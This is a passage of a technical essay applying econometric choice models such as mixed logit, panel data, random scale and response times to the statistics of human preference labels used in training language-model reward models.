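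Leaving those random terms aside, choices reveal a total weight of $v\gamma + \tau$ on confidence and $v\kappa$ on correctness. Suppose these are 0.9 and 0.3. If the ratings show that confidence raises the stated probability by 0.2 and actual correctness raises it by 0.1, then $v = 0.3/0.1 = 3$. Belief accounts for $3 \times 0.2 = 0.6$ of the weight on confidence, and the remaining 0.3 is a taste for the tone. The calculation works only if annotators can detect at least some errors. If $\kappa$ is zero, actual correctness affects neither the ratings nor the choices, and the ratio is undefined.

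Such data would cost more than ordinary preference labels, because annotators would have to give a probability for each response and experts would have to verify a sample. Tone would also have to vary independently of correctness. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) did this by randomly assigning hedged, neutral or confident wording to explanations of a model's reasoning, both with and without errors.

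The factuality ratings may also be biased by annotators' overall opinion of a response. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowdworkers a response written for a different prompt, with instructions to judge factuality regardless of the request. The mismatch should not affect whether the response's statements are true, but the crowdworkers still rated such responses as less factual. Their low opinion of a response apparently lowered its factuality rating, whereas the hybrid model assumes that perceived factuality affects the overall opinion. An analyst using that model would then mistake general dislike for a belief about errors and could overestimate how much annotators value correctness.

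One way round this is to change annotators' beliefs directly, by telling them the result of an expert check for a random selection of the verified pairs and withholding it for the rest. The texts would stay the same, so any difference in choices would come from the information. If annotators trusted the check completely, their choices between a correct and an incorrect answer would show the full value they place on correctness. Their choices without the information would show how much of that value still affects their choices when they must judge correctness themselves. The developer could then base the correctness part of the reward on verification and use preference labels for tone and other properties that annotators can see. For questions that experts cannot settle, ratings can still show that a confident tone makes people more likely to believe an answer, but they cannot show whether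 that extra trust is justified.

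## How many choices each person makes

Each household in the electricity survey made about twelve choices, and Revelt and Train knew which choices came from the same household. Economists call such data a panel. Annotators often judge far more pairs than that, but a dataset is not a panel if it doesn't record which judgments came from the same annotator. Without that record, some questions about annotators' tastes can't be answered, however many labels a developer collects.

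### Why one person's choices belong together

Suppose half of all annotators pick bulleted lists over prose 90% of the time, and the other half pick them 10% of the time. An annotator from the first group has an 81% chance of picking lists twice in a row, and one from the second group has a 1% chance. If we don't know which group an annotator belongs to, the chance is the average of the two, 41%. Averaging the 90% and 10% rates first would give a 50% chance of picking lists each time, and so 25% for two in a row. That is correct only if two different annotators, drawn at random, make the two choices.

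Mixed logit multiplies before it averages for the same reason. Write $L(y_t \mid \beta)$ for the logit probability of a single choice $y_t$, given tastes $\beta$. The mixed logit probability of a whole sequence $y$ is then, as before,

$$P(y\mid\theta)=\int\Big[\prod_{t=1}^{T}L(y_t\mid\beta)\Big]\,g(\beta\mid\theta)\,d\beta ,$$

and not

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\int L(y_t\mid\beta)\,g(\beta\mid\theta)\,d\beta .$$

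The second formula assumes that the person draws new tastes before every choice. In this example, the probability of choosing ten lists in a row is 17% under the first formula and 0.1% under the second. The second formula would give the same probabilities if every annotator tossed a coin, so researchers could not use a model fitted with it to distinguish this population from one of coin-tossers.

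The first formula assumes that a person's tastes stay constant and that, given those tastes, the random terms are independent across choices. Tastes are less likely to stay constant for contractors who label for months and receive new instructions than for households that answer a survey in one sitting.

Once the researcher has estimated the population distribution, Bayes' rule locates each person within it:

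$$h(\beta\mid y,\theta)=\frac{P(y\mid\beta)\,g(\beta\mid\theta)}{P(y\mid\theta)} .$$

Here $P(y\mid\beta)$ is the bracketed product above. Tastes gain weight if they make the person's actual choices likely, and lose weight otherwise. In the example, an annotator who picks a list once has a 90% probability of belonging to the list-loving group, and their predicted chance of picking a list next time rises from 50% to 82%. After three lists in a row, that chance is 90%, which is the maximum because even the list-loving group picks prose 10% of the time.

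### What ten or fifty choices reveal

Revelt and Train tested the method on simulated customers whose true tastes they knew. They built 50 datasets, each with 300 customers who chose among three alternatives described by four attributes. Two coefficients were the same for everyone, and the other two varied across customers with a mean and variance of one.

| Choices per customer | Average error in an estimated taste | Standard deviation of the estimated tastes |
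|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.82 |
| 20 | 0.35 | 0.89 |
| 50 | 0.24 | 0.95 |

With no observed choices, the best estimate for every customer is the population mean. One choice lowers the error by a tenth, and ten choices lower it by a little under half. Each additional choice then helps less, so going from 20 choices to 50 lowers the error about as much as going from 10 to 20.

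The last column would reach 1 if the researchers knew everyone's tastes exactly, but values below 1 overstate how much they have learned. A standard deviation of 0.41 after one choice means the estimates capture $0.41^2$, or 17%, of the variance in tastes, and after ten choices they capture about two-thirds. The simulation is also a favourable case, since Revelt and Train gave the method the true population distribution and each customer had only two unknown tastes.

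With real electricity customers, they checked the estimates by predicting each household's last choice. Random guessing among four suppliers would give the chosen one a probability of 0.25. Their best-fitting model gave it an average probability of 0.35 using only the population distribution of tastes, and 0.50 when it also used the household's earlier choices. Adding those choices raised the probability for 260 of the 361 households, by an average of 0.26, and lowered it for the other 101, by an average of 0.12.

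Revelt and Train suggest several reasons for the failures. The last situation may have required a trade-off the household had not faced before. They had also dropped attributes that had no significant effect in the population as a whole, and a few households may have cared about those.

The individual estimates can be specific. For example, the third household in the data minds a longer contract almost twice as much as the average household does. Unlike most households, it also prefers another well-known company to its local utility.

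A panel also lets analysts check the assumed shape of the taste distribution. If the model is right, the households' individual distributions should average to the population distribution. When the researchers allowed for uncertainty in their population estimates, three of their four models failed this check for time-of-day and seasonal rates. The fourth, in which everyone must dislike those rates to some degree, passed and also fitted the data best.

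### How many choices annotators make

Many annotators make plenty of choices by the standard of the simulation. The table compares the electricity survey with the annotation datasets described earlier. The InstructGPT figure assumes that 40 labelers shared the 33,000 prompts equally.

| Data | People | Choices per person | Identifier linking a person's choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity survey | 361 | About 12 | Yes |
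| MultiPref | 227 | About 184 | Yes |
| Community Alignment | 3,196 | 16 or more conversations for some people | Yes |
| PRISM | More than 1,500 | Several conversations | Yes |
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | Roughly 115 | Unknown for any one worker | No |
| InstructGPT | About 40 | About 825 rankings of four to nine responses | Labels not public |

Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) note in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that large datasets are often anonymous or have too few comparisons per labeler. Anonymity is much easier to fix, because a company that hires annotators normally knows who made each choice and could replace each name with a random code before releasing the data.

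How many comparisons are enough depends on how many tastes the model contains. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, consider people whose reward is a weighted sum of known features. If $p$ is the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$, then

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta'\big(\psi(x,y_1)-\psi(x,y_2)\big),$$

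where $\psi$ lists the features. Each comparison gives one equation, so finding $d$ weights takes at least $d$ comparisons with sufficiently varied features. It takes many more in practice, because a single label shows which response won and not the probability $p$.

MultiPref has 184 judgments per annotator, while the smallest reward model that Liu and colleagues tabulate has 768 features. That is too few judgments to estimate a separate weight on every feature for each annotator. An analyst can reduce the features to a short list of named dimensions, or use the population distribution to estimate what a person's own choices leave uncertain.

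### Three explanations for an even split

Suppose 1,000 anonymous annotators each judge the same pair once, and half choose each response. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) shows that at least three populations could produce this result. The annotators might all be alike and choose almost at random. They might belong to two equal groups with firm, opposite preferences. Or they might all consider the responses tied and pick one at random because the form does not allow ties.

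What a developer should do depends on the cause of the 50–50 split. A developer could average out random noise, might offer two camps different responses, and has no reason to favour either response if everyone considers them tied. Collecting more anonymous labels would confirm the split without showing which of these caused it.

Asking the same people twice helps. In all three populations, two different annotators disagree half the time. Members of firm camps never contradict themselves, whereas noisy or indifferent annotators do so half the time. Saravanan and colleagues turn this into a general measure. Code a choice of A as $+1$ and a choice of B as $-1$, and let $Y^{(1)}$ and $Y^{(2)}$ be two labels from one annotator. Their covariance is

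$$\tau=\operatorname{Cov}\big(Y^{(1)},Y^{(2)}\big)=2\,\big(D_{\text{different}}-D_{\text{same}}\big),$$

where $D_{\text{different}}$ is how often two annotators disagree and $D_{\text{same}}$ is how often one annotator disagrees with themselves. The measure $\tau$ is 1 for the firm camps and 0 for the other two populations. To separate noise from ties, the form needs a "no preference" button.

Uneven splits are ambiguous too. If A wins 70% of the time, 40% of annotators may firmly prefer A while the other 60% have no preference and choose at random.

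The covariance formula assumes that an annotator's two answers are related only through stable tastes. Memory would break this assumption. If indifferent annotators remember and repeat half of their earlier answers, they contradict themselves only 25% of the time, and $\tau$ comes out at 0.5 although nobody has a preference. Leaving a few weeks between the two questions would reduce the problem. Annotators can also repeat an answer because they repeat a mistake, such as always trusting the more confident text, so a high $\tau$ does not prove that tastes differ.

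Saravanan and colleagues tested their method only on synthetic data, with 512 anonymous labels per pair and up to 64 pairs of repeated labels. Ordinary annotation collects one label per pair. A developer would therefore have to repeat questions for a small sample of pairs, or pool many pairs that raise the same issue, such as whether to use lists or prose.

### A majority with weak preferences

Anonymous labels can also hide which response is better on average. Suppose 70% of annotators favour response A by 1 unit of utility and 30% favour response B by 4. A wins

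$$0.7\times\sigma(1)+0.3\times\sigma(-4)=51.7\%$$

of comparisons. The average utility gap is $0.7\times1-0.3\times4=-0.5$, which favours B. A population in which everyone favours A by 0.07 would also choose A 51.7% of the time, and there the average favours A. Both populations produce the same anonymous data, so no method of analysis can tell which response has the higher average utility.

Shirali and colleagues prove a general version of this. With at least two responses and two types of user, anonymous comparisons cannot reveal the ranking by average reward. The result assumes that choice probabilities vary continuously with utility gaps, as they do in logit, and it allows the types to have any rewards. It holds for unlimited data and for every pair of responses a developer might collect, and it covers DPO as well as reward models. (An ordinary reward model fitted to such data still produces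 a ranking, but by Borda count.)

They also prove that estimators that minimize an average loss over data points cannot recover even the variance of the reward gap across users. A developer therefore cannot use anonymous labels to check whether differences in taste are small enough to ignore.

Software will still fit a mixed logit to anonymous binary labels if the analyst assumes a shape for the distribution of tastes, such as a normal distribution. The assumed shape then supplies information that the data lack. For example, a normal distribution poorly represents a population in which a 30% minority all have tastes far from everyone else's.

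### Rankings and a third option

Economists have a similar impossibility result for choices from larger sets. *Partial Identification of Heterogeneity in Preference Orderings Over Discrete Choices* (Sher, Fox and colleagues, 2011) assumes that each person has a fixed ranking of the alternatives, the alternatives have no stated attributes, and researchers see only what share of the population picks each alternative from each possible set. These shares determine how common each ranking is when there are three alternatives, but not when there are four or more. This is because four alternatives have 24 possible rankings, while the shares supply at most 23 independent equations. With seven alternatives, there are 5,040 rankings and at most 430 equations.

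An example from *MoPLEx* shows the problem. Answer A is detailed and high quality, B is brief and high quality, C is detailed and low quality, and D is brief and low quality.

- **Population 1.** Half rank them A, B, C, D and half rank them B, A, D, C. Everyone prefers either detail or brevity throughout.
- **Population 2.** Half rank them A, B, D, C and half rank them B, A, C, D. Everyone who prefers detail in one pair prefers brevity in the other.

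Each answer gets the same share of choices in both populations, whichever set of these answers people choose from. Anonymous rankings of any three answers are also the same. But two choices by the same person, one between A and B and one between C and D, are enough to tell the populations apart. Sher and colleagues therefore point to panel data or complete rankings as solutions.

Sher and colleagues show how to use choice shares, even without a panel, to find the proportion of people who prefer the best option in one set to the best option in another. For example, a developer could let people choose among six drafts, three from each of two models, to learn how many would rather have a choice among the first model's three than among the second's.

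Adding known attributes makes the problem easier, but not when people choose between pairs of responses. In a counterexample from Chidambaram and colleagues, half of users have tastes $\beta$ and the other half have $-\beta$. Every response then wins exactly half of its comparisons, whatever $\beta$ is, so the labels are the same as they would be if users had no preferences.

Offering a third option can distinguish users with opposing preferences from indifferent users. Suppose a short, a medium and a long answer have lengths coded $-1$, $0$ and $1$, and the coefficient on length is $2$ for half of users and $-2$ for the other half. In pairs, each answer wins half the time, as it would if users were indifferent. When users choose among all three, the short and long answers each get 44% of choices and the medium one gets 12%. Indifferent users would choose each answer a third of the time.

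Chidambaram and colleagues apply a theorem from econometrics, by Fox and coauthors, to show that one choice among three or more responses per user can determine the whole taste distribution. The theorem requires that

- utility is a weighted sum of known features, plus the usual logit noise;
- the features vary continuously in every direction around zero;
- tastes are independent of the features of the responses shown; and
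- the taste distribution does not have extremely heavy tails.

The linearity assumption matters a good deal because the 44–12–44 split could also come from users who all mildly dislike medium-length answers. Comparing answers in pairs would distinguish the two populations, since these users would choose the long answer over the medium one 79% of the time, while the divided population would do so 50% of the time. When people write their own prompts, as they do in PRISM, independence fails if programmers who like terse answers mostly ask about code. A reward model learns its features during training, so they are not known in the sense the theorem requires.

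*MoPLEx* does not rely on known features and has stricter requirements. It adapts an earlier result that a mixture of $k$ groups is not identified from rankings of $2k-1$ responses or fewer. Two groups therefore need rankings of at least four responses, and four groups need at least eight. To lengthen short rankings, *MoPLEx* generates extra responses and places them below the ones that annotators ranked. A scoring model's scores matched this placement for about 81% of the extra responses. But annotators never see the extra responses, so anything the longer rankings add comes from the assumption that annotators would have ranked those responses last.

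In a simulation by Chidambaram and colleagues, each user made one choice according to one of three artificial personalities, two of which were exact opposites. Their method alternates between estimating which personality each user has and training a language model for each personality. With choices among three phrases instead of two, accuracy for the opposed personalities rose from 51.5% and 55.0% to 58.4% for both. For the third it fell slightly, from 65.1% to 63.4%. Models trained on a large dataset with known personalities scored 71% to 77%, so three options can make the tastes recoverable in principle and still leave accuracy well below what is achievable with more information.

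Rankings of four to nine responses, like InstructGPT's, come closer to a panel, since all the pairs from one ranking share an annotator. A developer who wants to study differences in taste should keep each ranking intact, because fitting the pairs as if each came from a new person ignores which pairs share an annotator.

### Two labels from one person

Shirali and colleagues propose a correction to DPO that needs only two comparisons known to come from the same user. The prompts and responses can differ between the two. A separate model learns from many such pairs how likely it is that one user will make both choices. Applied to the same comparison twice, this model estimates how much users differ, for the reason that repeated labels do. Let $\bar\Delta$ be the average reward gap between two responses and $V$ the variance of that gap across users. The corrected choice probability is

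$$\sigma(\bar\Delta)+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma''(\bar\Delta)\,V .$$

Ordinary DPO keeps only the first term, as though everyone had the average reward gap. The second term comes from a Taylor expansion around that average, so the correction assumes most users are not too far from it. In a small artificial environment with three user types, ordinary DPO favoured the responses that the middle type liked best, although the favourites of the other two types had higher average rewards. The corrected version favoured the responses with the highest average reward.

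Two labels per person are still not enough in general. In the 70–30 example, a random annotator asked twice has a 37.4% chance of choosing A both times. In a second population, half favour A by 1.69 and half favour B by 1.45. A again wins 51.7% of comparisons, and the chance of choosing it twice is again 37.4%, but the average now favours A by 0.12. A third label would help, because the chance of choosing A three times is 27% in the first population and 30% in the second. If an analyst knows that there are exactly two groups, three independent labels per person are enough to work out the groups' sizes and preferences, but more groups require more labels.

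A developer who already knows each annotator's type can collect one label from every type for each pair. Shirali and colleagues show that DPO can then learn the average reward by using only the pairs on which all types agree. Suppose type $u$ has a reward gap $\Delta_u$ in favour of A. Given that the types agree, the probability that they agree on A is

$$\frac{\prod_u\sigma(\Delta_u)}{\prod_u\sigma(\Delta_u)+\prod_u\sigma(-\Delta_u)}=\sigma\Big(\sum_u\Delta_u\Big),$$

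which depends only on the sum of the gaps, and hence on their average.

Requiring agreement wastes nearly all the labels. A panel of ten people representing the 70–30 population agrees only about once in 10,000 attempts, though 99% of those agreements are on B. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any direct loss of this kind that learns the right policy must discard every disagreement. They suggest fitting a separate reward model for each type and averaging the scores, which uses all the labels but again requires knowing who belongs to which type.

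### Response times

Echenique and colleagues can recover the average preference from one anonymous choice per person if the developer also records how long each choice took. They use psychology's drift-diffusion model, in which evidence accumulates with random fluctuations at an average rate $v$, the person's utility gap between options A and B. The person chooses A when the total reaches $b$ and B when it reaches $-b$. The probability of choosing A is $\sigma(2bv)$, the logit formula, and the average time is $\frac{b}{v}\tanh(bv)$, so people with stronger preferences tend to decide faster.

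With $b=\tfrac12$ in the 70–30 example, the majority take 0.23 units of time on average and the minority 0.12. The people who choose B tend to decide faster, which is a clue that they care more. If everyone has the same tastes, dividing the average choice (again coded $+1$ or $-1$) by twice the average time gives exactly $v$. In the mixed population, the same calculation gives 0.09 in favour of A, although the true mean is $-0.5$. Echenique and colleagues instead derive a weight for each response time, such that the choice multiplied by its weight equals $v$ on average, whatever $v$ is. Averaging these weighted choices over everyone then gives the true mean.

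The method assumes that everyone needs the same amount of evidence before deciding (the threshold $b$). If thresholds differed, a hasty annotator would look like one with strong preferences. In tests on 98 people choosing between a smaller reward now and a larger one later, estimates from 5,000 anonymous choices had a cosine similarity of about 0.998 with the average of the participants' individual tastes, where 1 means the same direction. Ignoring response times gave 0.993 to 0.994, so choices alone already came very close.

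Text annotation is a harder setting because much of the time goes into reading, which depends on the length of the responses and on the reader. Echenique and colleagues discuss an adjustment for time spent taking in the alternatives, but they also estimate $b$ mainly from the fastest choices, and in annotation many of those may come from people who clicked without reading. Standard preference datasets do not record response times, so nobody can yet check how well the method works on them.

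### Inferring tastes from a few examples

Personalization methods try to learn a new user's tastes from a few labelled pairs. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) describes one such method. One network maps several of a user's comparisons to a probability distribution over a hidden vector $z$. The reward model then takes $z$ and the response as inputs. This closely resembles mixed logit, with $z$ in place of $\beta$ and a trained network approximating Bayes' rule. Poddar and colleagues report predictions 10% to 25% better than those of existing methods on language tasks where users' preferences conflict.

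The method still needs a panel, because training the network requires groups of labels from the same annotator. But a long panel from earlier annotators can make up for a short one from a new user if the new user's tastes resemble those of the earlier annotators.

Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, show that a simplified transformer, the type of network behind language models, can make biased predictions for a new person even after unlimited binary examples. The bias arises because the network condenses the examples into a single average and applies the same linear formula to everyone. The labels contain enough information to avoid this, since unlimited and varied comparisons from one person determine that person's weights on known features.

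Their remedy is to add response times. They tested it with GPT-2, a small language model, on data from 42 people choosing between pairs of foods. For people unlike those in the training data, accuracy was as follows:

| Examples from the new people | Choices only | Choices and response times |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 58.1% | 60.5% |
| 8 | 62.5% | 66.7% |
| 16 | 63.1% | 70.5% |

The model did noticeably better with sixteen examples that included response times than with sixteen that did not. But participants had already rated every food from $-10$ to $10$, and the model received those ratings as features. It therefore had to learn only how each person combined the ratings of the two foods in a pair. A new chatbot user supplies no such ratings, so the model would also have to learn the user's tastes from the examples.

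## Noisy answers and different tastes

A developer would want to discount the labels of a careless annotator but keep those of an annotator with unusual tastes. Both disagree with the majority, and choice data often cannot show which kind an annotator is.

In a choice model, carelessness appears as low scale. Give person $n$ the taste coefficients $\beta_n$ and a scale $s_n$ that shrinks the random term:

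$$U_{nj}=\beta_n'X_j+\frac{1}{s_n}\,\varepsilon_{nj}.$$

Multiplying every utility by $s_n$ changes nothing about which option comes out on top, so two options with attribute difference $d$ give

$$P_n=\sigma\big(s_n\,\beta_n'd\big).$$

Scale $s_n$ and tastes $\beta_n$ enter the choice probabilities only as a product, so doubling $s_n$ and halving $\beta_n$ leaves every probability the same. No number of choices can separate the two. Software usually sets the scale to one, which Hess and Rose point out in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?* amounts to saying that only the product is identified.

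### Three annotators

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe compare answers that differ in whether they cite a source and in length, measured in hundreds of words. Their products $s_n\beta_n$ are $(2,-1)$ for Ana, $(1,-0.5)$ for Ben and $(2,0.5)$ for Chloe. Ana and Ben would both accept up to 200 extra words to get a source, so they differ only in scale. Chloe differs from them in taste because she likes longer answers.

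| Chance of choosing | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer with a source, at equal length | 88% | 73% | 88% |
| The answer that is 100 words longer, when both cite a source | 27% | 38% | 62% |

If each of them judges one pair of the kind in the top row, there is a 57% chance that all three pick the answer with a source and so give identical labels. Repeating that comparison indefinitely would show that Ben's choices differ and that Ana's and Chloe's are alike, although Ana shares her tastes with Ben. An analyst has to add the comparison in the bottom row to see that Ana's and Ben's weights are proportional and that Chloe's are not proportional to theirs.

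Even then, nobody can tell how noisy Chloe is, because two accounts fit every choice equally well. If all three value a source equally, Chloe is as consistent as Ana and mildly likes length. If instead they all feel equally strongly about length, whether they like it or dislike it, Chloe is as noisy as Ben and values a source twice as much as Ana does.

This affects any average of utilities across people. In the earlier example, 70% of annotators favoured response A by 1 and 30% favoured B by 4, so B had the higher average utility. But if the minority's random terms are a quarter the size of everyone else's, their true gap is only 1, and A's average utility is higher by 0.4. A long panel for each person would reveal the 1 and the 4, but not whether the minority has stronger preferences or smaller random terms.

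### What noise can do to a majority

As long as $s_n$ is positive, $s_n\beta_n'd$ has the same sign as $\beta_n'd$. Lowering the scale therefore moves a choice probability towards one half but never across it. If Ana became ten times noisier, she would choose the answer with a source 55% of the time instead of 88%. A large group of people who share her tastes will give that answer a majority, however much their scales vary.

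Small groups are less dependable. When each annotator has a 62% chance of picking the response they all prefer, a majority of five picks the other response 28% of the time. More labels would fix this.

Larger samples would not solve the problem when noisy answers are mixed with different tastes. Suppose 60% of annotators favour response A by 0.5, measured relative to their noise, and 40% favour B by 2. A wins only 42% of comparisons, although most annotators prefer it, because the minority chooses more consistently. A larger sample only makes this result more certain.

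### The dispute over random scale

Econometricians have argued for years about whether a model can estimate how much scale varies across people. Fiebig, Keane and colleagues (2010), in *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*, proposed a mixed logit with an extra random multiplier. In its simpler form, a person's coefficients are

$$\theta_n=s_n(\bar\beta+\eta_n),$$

where $\bar\beta$ is the average taste, $\eta_n$ is the person's deviation from it, and $s_n$ follows a lognormal distribution, which allows only positive values. They fitted this model and its special cases to ten datasets. On all ten, two standard criteria that penalize extra parameters favoured a model with varying scale over ordinary mixed logit. They argued that varying scale accounts both for people who decide almost entirely by one attribute and for people who choose almost at random.

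Hess and Rose accept that some people answer more noisily than others, but they argue that a better fit does not show that they do. Multiplying two random quantities gives a distribution with a new shape, which may simply suit the data better. They tested this on a Danish survey in which 2,197 people made 17,020 choices between routes that differed in travel time and cost. The table shows each model's log-likelihood, where a value closer to zero means a better fit.

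| Assumed distribution of tastes | Without random scale | With random scale | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, uncorrelated | −9,663.6 | −9,367.5 | 296.1 |
| Normal, correlated | −9,654.0 | −9,347.3 | 306.7 |
| Lognormal, uncorrelated | −9,462.8 | −9,326.5 | 136.4 |
| Lognormal, correlated | −9,326.7 | −9,323.9 | 2.8 |

With normal tastes, adding one parameter for random scale improves the fit greatly. With correlated lognormal tastes, it improves the fit by no more than simulation error, because the product of two lognormal variables is lognormal, so the scaled tastes still have a correlated lognormal distribution. The uncorrelated lognormal model with random scale fits as well as the correlated model without it, and each has five parameters. An analyst who estimated the first model would report large differences in noise, while one who estimated the second would report that people who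 mind delay also mind cost.

Hess and Train (2017), in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*, explain the problem in terms of correlation. If scale varies across people, all of a person's coefficients grow or shrink together, so the coefficients are correlated. But tastes can be correlated for other reasons. For example, anglers who care more than average about the fish stock at a site also tend to care more about its scenery. The usual version of the generalized model has one parameter for correlation from all sources, so a significant estimate shows that the coefficients are correlated but doesn't identify the cause.

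Hess and Train would conclude at most that the data do not reject the pattern that scale alone would produce. They cite Keane and Wasi's tests on ten datasets, in which models with full correlation, scale only and no correlation each fitted some datasets best.

I find the critics' case convincing, since Hess and Rose's equally good models make opposite claims about the same choices.

Latent class models have the same ambiguity. Ana and Ben could belong to two classes that differ only in noise. An analyst who fits a two-class model to find annotators with different tastes may therefore separate careful annotators from careless ones instead.

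### Thousands of learned features

A full mixed logit with $K$ coefficients has $K(K-1)/2$ correlations. The New Zealand drivers chose between roads with six attributes, which gives 15. A reward model with 4,096 learned features would have 8,386,560. Annotation datasets don't have enough data to estimate that many, so the analyst has to restrict the model, and using a single scale parameter is an obvious way to do it.

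The generalized logit normally assumes that tastes are uncorrelated once scale is taken out. This makes little sense for learned features, however, because it depends on an arbitrary choice of which version of the features to use. As shown earlier, a network can mix its features together and adjust the weights without changing any score, and weights that are uncorrelated for one version will generally be correlated for another.

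If Ben's weights are half of Ana's for one version of the features, they are half for every equivalent version. A developer can therefore sensibly ask whether two annotators have proportional weights, even when the individual weights mean nothing.

### Estimating how rational annotators are

Some annotation researchers estimate scale directly and call it rationality. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, give all annotators the same reward and multiply it by a scale that depends on their characteristics $z$:

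$$P(y_1\succ y_2)=\sigma\Big(s(z)\big[r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big]\Big),\qquad s(z)=\psi_0(z)+\gamma'\psi(z).$$

Here $\psi_0$ and $\psi$ are known functions of the characteristics. The model requires $\psi_0$ to be nonzero for at least some annotators and fixes its coefficient at one. This term lets the data determine both $\gamma$ and the rewards, because without it one could double $\gamma$, halve every reward and predict the same choices.

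That assumption only sets the unit of measurement. A much stronger assumption, that everyone has the same reward, separates noise from taste. Any difference between groups must then appear as a difference in scale.

Suppose the shared reward has Ana's weights and Chloe's random terms are as large as Ana's. In every pair, only one answer cites a source, and it is equally often 100 words longer or 100 words shorter than the other. The best-fitting scale is 1 for Ana, 0.5 for Ben and 0.73 for Chloe. Chloe would appear 27% less rational than Ana, when she just likes longer answers. An annotator with weights $(-2,1)$ would get a scale of $-1$. Liu and colleagues allow negative values and interpret them as non-expert or adversarial behaviour, but opposite tastes would also produce them.

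They fitted the model to 42,306 pairs from PRISM, using participants' age, education, religion, familiarity with language models and other characteristics. Relative to the baseline group, the scale was 0.188 higher for people aged 35 to 44, 0.252 for those aged 45 to 54 and 0.283 for those aged 55 to 64. It was 0.203 higher for people somewhat familiar with language models. The confidence intervals are narrow and exclude zero, but they measure sampling error on the assumption that the model is right, so they cannot rule out that older participants' tastes are closer to the shared reward.

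Assuming a shared reward can also distort the estimated reward. When Hess and Rose let the Danish travellers differ only in scale, the estimated value of an hour's travel time fell from 37.91 kroner in plain logit to 8.65. The scale-only model also fitted far worse than the models that let tastes differ. The simplified mixed logit in *MixDPO* also assumes a shared reward.

### Calibrating ratings

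Ratings contain some information that choices lack. A choice model measures utility relative to the size of the random term, so an analyst cannot measure that size independently. PRISM participants also scored responses on a scale of about 100 points, so an analyst can measure how many points each score lies from a prediction.

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, uses these scores to calibrate a reward model to each rater. The predicted score is $a_n r(x,y)+c_n$, where the slope $a_n$ says how many points rater $n$ adds for one more unit of reward and the offset $c_n$ captures how generous the rater is in general. Most people supply too few ratings to estimate either precisely, so the method pulls each estimate towards the population average. A person's own estimate receives the weight

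$$\omega_n=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+V_n},$$

where $\tau^2$ is the variance of the true values across people and $V_n$ is the sampling variance of this person's estimate. Someone with few ratings has a large $V_n$ and ends up close to the average.

For 1,394 PRISM participants, this reduced the typical prediction error from 25.5 to 23.3 points, or by 8.58%. Separate calibration without shrinkage reduced it to 23.7. Most of the improvement came from accounting for how generously each participant scored. Adjusting only the offsets reduced the error by 7.46%, while adjusting only the slopes reduced it by 0.74%. Adjusting the offsets reduced the error even when Raj shuffled the reward scores so that they carried no information about the responses.

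An offset cancels out when one person compares two responses, and a positive slope cannot change their order. Raj proves that calibration with positive slopes leaves pairwise accuracy unchanged, and accuracy was 68.34% both before and after calibration. The average log-likelihood loss on held-out pairs fell by 5.7%, but a minority of users accounted for the gain, and the loss on the typical pair barely changed. A formula that had forecast the gains well on other datasets predicted an improvement of 17.96% on MultiPref, whose labels are ordered preferences instead of numerical ratings, but the actual improvement was 0.47%.

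So calibration helps predict scores but does little to help learn which response a person prefers. The slopes also reflect differences in taste, as well as noise and rating style. A rater whose tastes differ from the shared reward will have a shallow slope even if they use the whole scale and never contradict themselves.

Raj also checked whether six participant characteristics could replace individual calibration. After correction for multiple tests, only the relationship between gender and the offset remained significant, and it explained 1.8% of the variance.

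### The shape of the random term

So far, noise has meant a logit random term of varying size, but its shape matters too. The link function turns a reward gap into a choice probability, and Bradley-Terry models assume it is $\sigma$.

Suppose annotators follow a logit 90% of the time and click at random the other 10%. The true link is then $0.05+0.9\,\sigma(\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the reward gap. If correctness is worth 4, a correct answer wins 93.4% of comparisons with an otherwise identical incorrect one, and a plain logit estimates the gap as 2.65. If a formatting feature is worth 1.1, the logit estimates 0.97.

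The lapses shrink the large gap more than the small one, which can change a ranking. A correct answer without formatting has a true value of 4, compared with 3.3 for an incorrect answer with three formatting features. If the developer estimates each property's value from pairs that differ only in that property, the correct answer gets 2.65 and the incorrect one gets 2.91, so the incorrect answer ranks higher. Multiplying all the estimates by a single scale factor can't correct this.

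*Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) drops the assumption of a known link. This revives methods that Manski, Cosslett and other econometricians developed for choice data. One version calculates the reward gaps that a candidate policy implies and finds the non-decreasing curve that best relates those gaps to the observed choices. It then picks the policy whose gaps and curve together fit best.

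The scale of the reward remains unknown, because multiplying the rewards by a positive number and rescaling the curve to match gives the same probabilities. In ordinary training, the optimal policy depends on $r/\lambda$, so noisier annotators produce smaller fitted rewards and a policy that moves less from the reference model. Kallus avoids the problem by fixing how far the policy may move, measured by a divergence such as Kullback-Leibler. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number then leaves the best policy unchanged.

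An unknown link function can also account for one kind of variation between annotators. If annotators share a reward function, differ only in the positive factor that scales it, and receive pairs at random, their average choice probability still increases with the reward gap, so researchers don't need to estimate how rational each annotator is.

It cannot account for different tastes. Kallus assumes a common average reward and random terms that do not depend on the prompt or the responses. With Ana and Chloe in the same dataset, two pairs of responses can have the same average reward gap but different choice probabilities, so no single curve fits both. The assumption about random terms also fails if annotators make more mistakes on long or technical answers.

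### Non-attitudes and inconsistent annotators

All these models rest on the assumption that there is a preference underneath the noise. Survey researchers have long doubted this for some questions. In a study published in 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people's answers to the same policy question at different times were almost unrelated. He called such answers non-attitudes. People gave them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

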